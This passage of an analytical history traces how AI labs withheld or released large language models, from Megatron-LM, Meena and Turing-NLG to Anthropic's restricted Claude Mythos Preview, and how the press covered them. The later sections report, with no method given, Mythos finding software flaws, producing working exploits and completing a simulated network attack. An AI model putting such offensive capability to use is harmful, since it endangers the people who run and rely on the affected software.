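Megatron-LM is the closest match to GPT-2, because Nvidia took GPT-2's design and enlarged it more than fivefold. Nvidia announced the model in August 2019, a week before OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. It published the code without mentioning misuse. Nvidia's web page on the project, *MegatronLM*, opens with the claim "Larger language models are dramatically more useful". According to *Megatron-LM* (2019), the paper that followed, Nvidia released weights only for a smaller model.

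Nvidia's researchers spent most of their effort fitting the model onto the hardware. A model much above a billion parameters was too big for the memory of a single graphics chip, so they divided the calculations inside each layer among eight chips. They ran 64 of these groups side by side, 512 chips in all, and trained the model in 9.2 days. They needed only a few changes to ordinary transformer code, and they made those changes freely available. Anyone with enough chips could now use the code to train a larger model than the one OpenAI was still withholding.

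The first results showed little benefit from size. Nvidia had trained its model on 37 gigabytes of web text, about as much as OpenAI had used, and reported a perplexity of 17.41 on the test made from Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 had scored 17.48. If the two companies measured perplexity in the same way, more than five times as many parameters had barely improved the score. After about six passes through the text, Nvidia's model had begun to memorise it instead of learning anything more general.

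By 5 September, Nvidia had retrained on 174 gigabytes, and perplexity fell to 10.81. A 2.5-billion-parameter model reached 12.68 on the larger text, far better than the 8.3-billion-parameter model had on the smaller one. Some of this improvement came from adding Wikipedia to the training text, which helps on a test made from Wikipedia even after the test articles are removed. On LAMBADA, the 2.5-billion-parameter model scored 61.52% and the largest 66.51%, both without the filter that OpenAI had used. That is about three points per doubling, much like the last step between GPT-2's own sizes. Anyone who followed both rounds of results would have learned that a larger model helps only with enough data, which was more useful to a laboratory planning its budget than anything in the warnings about GPT-2.

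OpenAI's secrecy may have helped Nvidia slightly with the retraining by provoking other people to gather text. Nvidia's larger collection included OpenWebText, a public substitute for the training text that OpenAI kept private, and the news articles used to train Grover. But a company that could spare 512 chips could also have collected web pages for itself.

Trade journalists focused on size. VentureBeat's headline announced the world's largest model of its kind. AIwire (2019) reported Nvidia's view that language models improve as they get bigger and train on more data, and CRN's *Nvidia Sets New Conversational AI Records, Shares Code To Help Others* called larger models the key to more accurate conversation. These readers encountered the modest claim more directly than most newspaper readers had in February, when none of a dozen headlines about GPT-2 mentioned its size.

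One explanation is that the warning about GPT-2 drew attention away from the more technical story. But companies also influence their coverage. Nvidia led with size because it sells the chips that large models need, while OpenAI had given reporters a story about ethics. Even VentureBeat, whose February report led with GPT-2's test scores instead of its dangers, did not mention size in the headline. Trade readers in August 2019 also already had a rough idea of what a large language model was, partly because of GPT-2.

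GPT-2 also influenced Nvidia, as the company acknowledged. In its August announcement, Nvidia credited GPT-2 with showing that larger text generators, trained on more unlabelled text, write coherently, and it presented the Megatron project as an investigation of such enormous models. This is some of the clearest evidence that GPT-2 led someone to build a bigger model. But Nvidia cited GPT-2's abilities and size, and never mentioned that OpenAI had held it back. On its project page, Nvidia gives BERT equal credit for showing the benefits of scale. A full release in February would have given Nvidia the same demonstration and saved its engineers some work.

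GPT-2's fame may also have given journalists a standard for comparing the sizes of other models. VentureBeat described Nvidia's model as about five times the size of GPT-2, and later articles on Meena and Turing-NLG made the same kind of comparison. Readers who remembered the alarming model from February could now learn that someone had built one several times larger. But VentureBeat also called Nvidia's model 24 times the size of BERT, which had become a standard for comparison without causing any alarm.

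### Models that companies quietly kept back

Google withheld its chatbot Meena without making much of the decision. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, published on 28 January, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that Meena had 1.7 times the capacity of GPT-2 and was trained on 8.5 times as much data. Near the end of the post, they said Google would not yet offer a public demonstration because of "challenges" with safety and bias. Google was weighing the risks and benefits of releasing the weights, and might release them in the coming months.

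Google apparently never released Meena, and it shared much less of the model than OpenAI had shared of GPT-2 on its first day. In April 2020, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, a paper from Facebook, said that Google had not released the model, the test conversations, or the wording of the question it put to its human judges. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) reported that research groups still could not reproduce Meena's results.

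Journalists hardly noticed that Google had not released its chatbot Meena. MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* mentions only in its last paragraph that readers cannot try Meena. It says this is probably a good thing, because Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist and misogynistic abuse within hours of its release in 2016. A year before the Meena article, the magazine had put GPT-2's potential for mass-producing fake news in a headline. The Irish Times' *Google's Meena may be world's first near-human chatbot* likewise led with how well Meena talked, and VentureBeat's *Meena is Google's attempt at making true conversational AI* reported without alarm that researchers might get access later.

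Keeping a model private was evidently not enough to make news. OpenAI had put its reasons for withholding GPT-2 at the centre of its announcement, and reporters wrote about those reasons. Google also gave reporters something else to write about, because its chatbot Meena told bad jokes about cows studying at Harvard. By 2020 people were already familiar with OpenAI withholding a language model, so Google might have attracted more notice if it had gone first. These differences make Meena a weak test of withholding on its own, but they all count against the idea that secrecy attracts attention automatically.

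Meena's contribution to the argument about scale went largely unreported. Paid judges decided whether each of its replies made sense and whether it was specific. Answering "I love tennis" with "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit almost any remark. On the average of the two measures, people scored 86% and the full version of Meena scored 79%. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) found that versions of Meena with lower perplexity scored higher with the judges. The fit across eight versions was very close (an R² of 0.93). They suggested that lowering perplexity further might be enough to reach the human score.

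OpenAI published its scaling laws in the same month. Anyone who read both papers could reason that spending on scale would lower a model's perplexity, and that lower perplexity would make it better at conversation. This reasoning is much closer to the investment claim than anything in the coverage of GPT-2. It is not conclusive, because Google's eight versions differed in design and training as well as size, and the trend might not have continued. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was among the people Google thanked for comments on drafts of the Meena paper, so researchers at rival laboratories could evidently discuss such work directly, without relying on newspapers.

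Microsoft announced Turing-NLG two weeks after Meena and said even less about danger. Microsoft says in *Turing-NLG* that it was following "the trend that larger natural language models lead to better results", and offers a private demonstration to a small group of academics for testing and feedback. It had found that larger models need fewer labelled examples to learn a new task. Labelled examples are expensive, so Microsoft thought it cheaper to train one large model and share it among many products than to train a new model for each. This gives a company a reason to pay for larger models even if it has no interest in general intelligence.

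On the same day, Microsoft gave away DeepSpeed, software that had helped it train the model on 256 chips instead of the 1,024 it would have needed with Nvidia's code alone. Microsoft probably wasn't keeping its own model back out of fear, since it was giving others better tools for building large ones. Companies also built on each other's code. In slides shown at the chip conference Hot Chips in 2020, Nvidia said that its Megatron code had been used to train Turing-NLG and had inspired Facebook's answer to Meena, BlenderBot, whose largest version had 9.4 billion parameters. Open code may have done more to produce larger models that year than any announcement, because it removed an obstacle for people who already wanted to build them.

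Headlines about Turing-NLG focused mostly on its size. BigDATAwire ran *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020), ITPro ran *Microsoft unveils 'largest ever' AI natural language model*, and VentureBeat ran *Microsoft trains world's largest Transformer language model*, which was nearly the same as its headline about Nvidia six months earlier. But a model's record size does not show whether a larger one would be worth the money. Turing-NLG's small gain over Megatron-LM led some researchers, shortly before GPT-3, to doubt that further scaling was the way forward.

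The one exception among the headlines was *Microsoft's Turing-NLG AI is so scary they will not let it out* (2020), published by the technology site Fudzilla on 12 February. Microsoft had not called its model scary or given danger as the reason for the private demonstration. The writer, who was plainly joking in places, seems to have assumed that a company that keeps a text generator to itself must be afraid of it. That assumption probably came from GPT-2. VentureBeat made the same connection more soberly when it compared the private demonstration with Meena and with the first stage of GPT-2's release. Some people had therefore learned from the GPT-2 story to expect danger when a company withheld a model.

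Microsoft cannot count as an independent convert to scale either, since it had announced its investment in OpenAI more than six months before Turing-NLG.

Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2's staged release, sorted models announced between 2018 and 2022 by how much their makers shared, from nothing to every component. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), she found that developers closed or limited access to language models more often after GPT-2's release, especially to models with more than about six billion parameters. The timing does not prove that other companies were copying OpenAI, because large models had also become expensive to build and potentially valuable to sell.

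The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* gives a different account, in which staged release never caught on and companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and then released them. Both accounts hold if "release" can mean either publishing a model's weights or giving customers access to it over the internet. Companies such as OpenAI, with GPT-3, gave access while keeping the weights private. By the early 2020s, a competitor could therefore learn very little from the fact that a laboratory was withholding its weights.

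### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but would not offer it to the public, even in this limited way, because it considered the model too capable at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Three of the seven people who had signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, had since co-founded Anthropic.

Anthropic gave the model to selected partners for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing. The Decoder lists eleven of them, including Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and reports that more than 40 other organisations got access to check important software. Anthropic planned to develop safeguards on a less risky model before making models as capable as Mythos widely available. It wanted to give defenders a head start, as OpenAI had in 2019, but unlike OpenAI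 it named the defenders and gave them the model on the first day.

The evidence was also much stronger. OpenAI had worried about what people might do with fluent text but had run few experiments to find out. Anthropic reported that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was 16 years old and was in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In a test on flaws in Firefox, Anthropic's previous model had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times.

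A software flaw is better evidence of a model's danger than a persuasive paragraph, because the program's maintainers can check whether the flaw exists. Readers of GPT-2's unicorn story had to decide for themselves how worried to be. In *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, Romero (2026) attributes the caution over GPT-2 to ignorance and contrasts it with Anthropic's message that it knew exactly what Mythos could do. The contrast is fair, but Romero was writing two days after Mythos was announced, when nearly everything known about it came from Anthropic.

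Outside testing followed within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models and has nothing to sell, found that Mythos solved 73% of its expert-level security problems, The Indian Express reported in late April. The institute also ran Mythos through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete every step, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. These were structured tests on practice systems, so they do not show how Mythos would fare against a well-defended company. In 2019, by contrast, journalists were the first outsiders to try the full GPT-2, and OpenAI's research partners did not report until August.

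### Commercial interest and the pull of a warning

Romero sensibly presumed that a company which leaves "a ton of money on the table" must have a good reason, but Anthropic was not giving up all the money. It committed up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. Once partners had used up the credits, they would pay $25 per million word fragments of input and $125 per million of output. The first users included some of the world's largest technology companies, which would be valuable customers for any laboratory. OpenAI had no such product to sell in February 2019, so a cynic has more reason to doubt Anthropic's motives. Romero put marketing first among the questions he expected readers to ask.

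A commercial motive would not make the flaws less real, but it is relevant to how Anthropic disclosed them. The company could have told the affected software makers privately and said little in public until they had fixed the problems. By announcing the model, it also told attackers that this kind of ability existed. This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, since the general idea was already in circulation. In late March, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek had published a widely discussed essay, "Vulnerability Research Is Cooked", arguing that AI programs would transform the search for software flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had noticed that AI-written reports of flaws had suddenly gone from rubbish to something he had to take seriously. However, Anthropic also had to recruit dozens of organisations to the defence, which it could hardly have done in secret.

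Mythos attracted attention from more powerful people than GPT-2 had. Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met the heads of large American banks in April to discuss it. On 23 April, India's finance minister told her country's banks to be highly vigilant. Most of this attention was probably a response to what the model could do. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone with the same list of flaws, finance ministers would presumably have been more alarmed.

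Some of the attention to Mythos can only have come from its maker's decision to withhold it. Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private chat group had got access to the model on the day of the announcement, which was news only because access was restricted. Commentators also compared Mythos with GPT-2 to explain why a company would keep its best model from the public. The Decoder's headline was about the "return" of models too dangerous to release, and Romero opened his essay with the same parallel.

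In coverage of Mythos, some writers treated GPT-2 as a false alarm and a reason to doubt new warnings, while others treated it as an early warning and a reason to take new ones seriously. The Decoder recalled that the industry had scoffed in 2019, but thought there was real evidence this time. The Indian Express wrote that the fears about GPT-2 had come to seem "somewhat overblown", then explained why Mythos deserved more concern. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* also began with GPT-2, and concluded that people should not dismiss Amodei's warnings.

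The Indian Express attributed the words "too dangerous to release" to Amodei himself, although OpenAI's announcement had not contained them. Mint attributed the judgement to OpenAI. After seven years, the story had become more definite than the original statement and had lost most of its connection with scale. The Decoder gave GPT-2's parameter count in passing, but these writers all remembered the model for the warning, and none presented it as the model that showed the value of size.

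Mythos can therefore help test whether a warning and a restricted release attract attention, though nobody can cleanly separate their effect from that of the model's abilities. It can hardly test whether they spread belief in scale. Anthropic said it had not specifically trained the model to exploit flaws, and attributed that skill to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". A newcomer might conclude that AI systems pick up dangerous skills as they become more capable overall, but would not learn how much of the improvement came from size.

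There were also few people left to persuade that scale mattered. Romero assumed that three to five companies could build something similar within months, which they could do only if they had already spent heavily on computing. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which made the five models released without a prominent warning from 2018 to 2020, were all partners in Project Glasswing. All three had been training models larger than GPT-2 for at least six years.
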